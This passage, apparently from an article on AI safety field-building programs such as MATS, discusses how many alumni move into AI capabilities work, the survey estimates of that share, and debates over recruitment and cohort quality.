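Astra now offers some places in field-building, and MATS has a founding and field-building track. ML4Good's governance camps take people who don't want to be researchers. Together, these options are still small. Kairos and Constellation estimated that earlier programs led to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

### Alumni who make AI more powerful

Some people leave a safety program and help build more capable AI. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. MATS had first reported 7%, before it removed people who had not completed one of the four programs or had answered too late for the main analysis. The LinkedIn researcher estimated about 4.5% across the nine fellowships, leaving out anyone on a company's safety team. In later career data from MATS, eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a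 capabilities job. If 80% work in safety, about 10% work on capabilities, several times the survey's 1.4%.

Defenders of the programs reply that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so each new person matters more there. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program added 500 to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But the improved ratio helps little if the 500 new capabilities researchers also bring dangerous systems closer, leaving safety researchers less time.

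In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a former recruiter at MIRI's workshops for programmers described the participant whose plans he had most obviously changed. That person started their conversation uninterested in AI safety and ended it wanting to work on it, but a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but warned that recruiters learn little from a short conversation about what someone will do next.

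Larger cohorts may make it harder to predict whether fellows will go into AI safety work. One critic claimed that half of recent MATS fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected this, and said that fellows' measured technical ability had kept rising as MATS became more selective. A participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts said the later one had fewer very weak members, but also fewer who were deeply impressive. The participant added that a few in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about the danger, though most were very worried about it, and suggested that MATS ask applicants some basic questions about alignment that they would have to answer without internet access.
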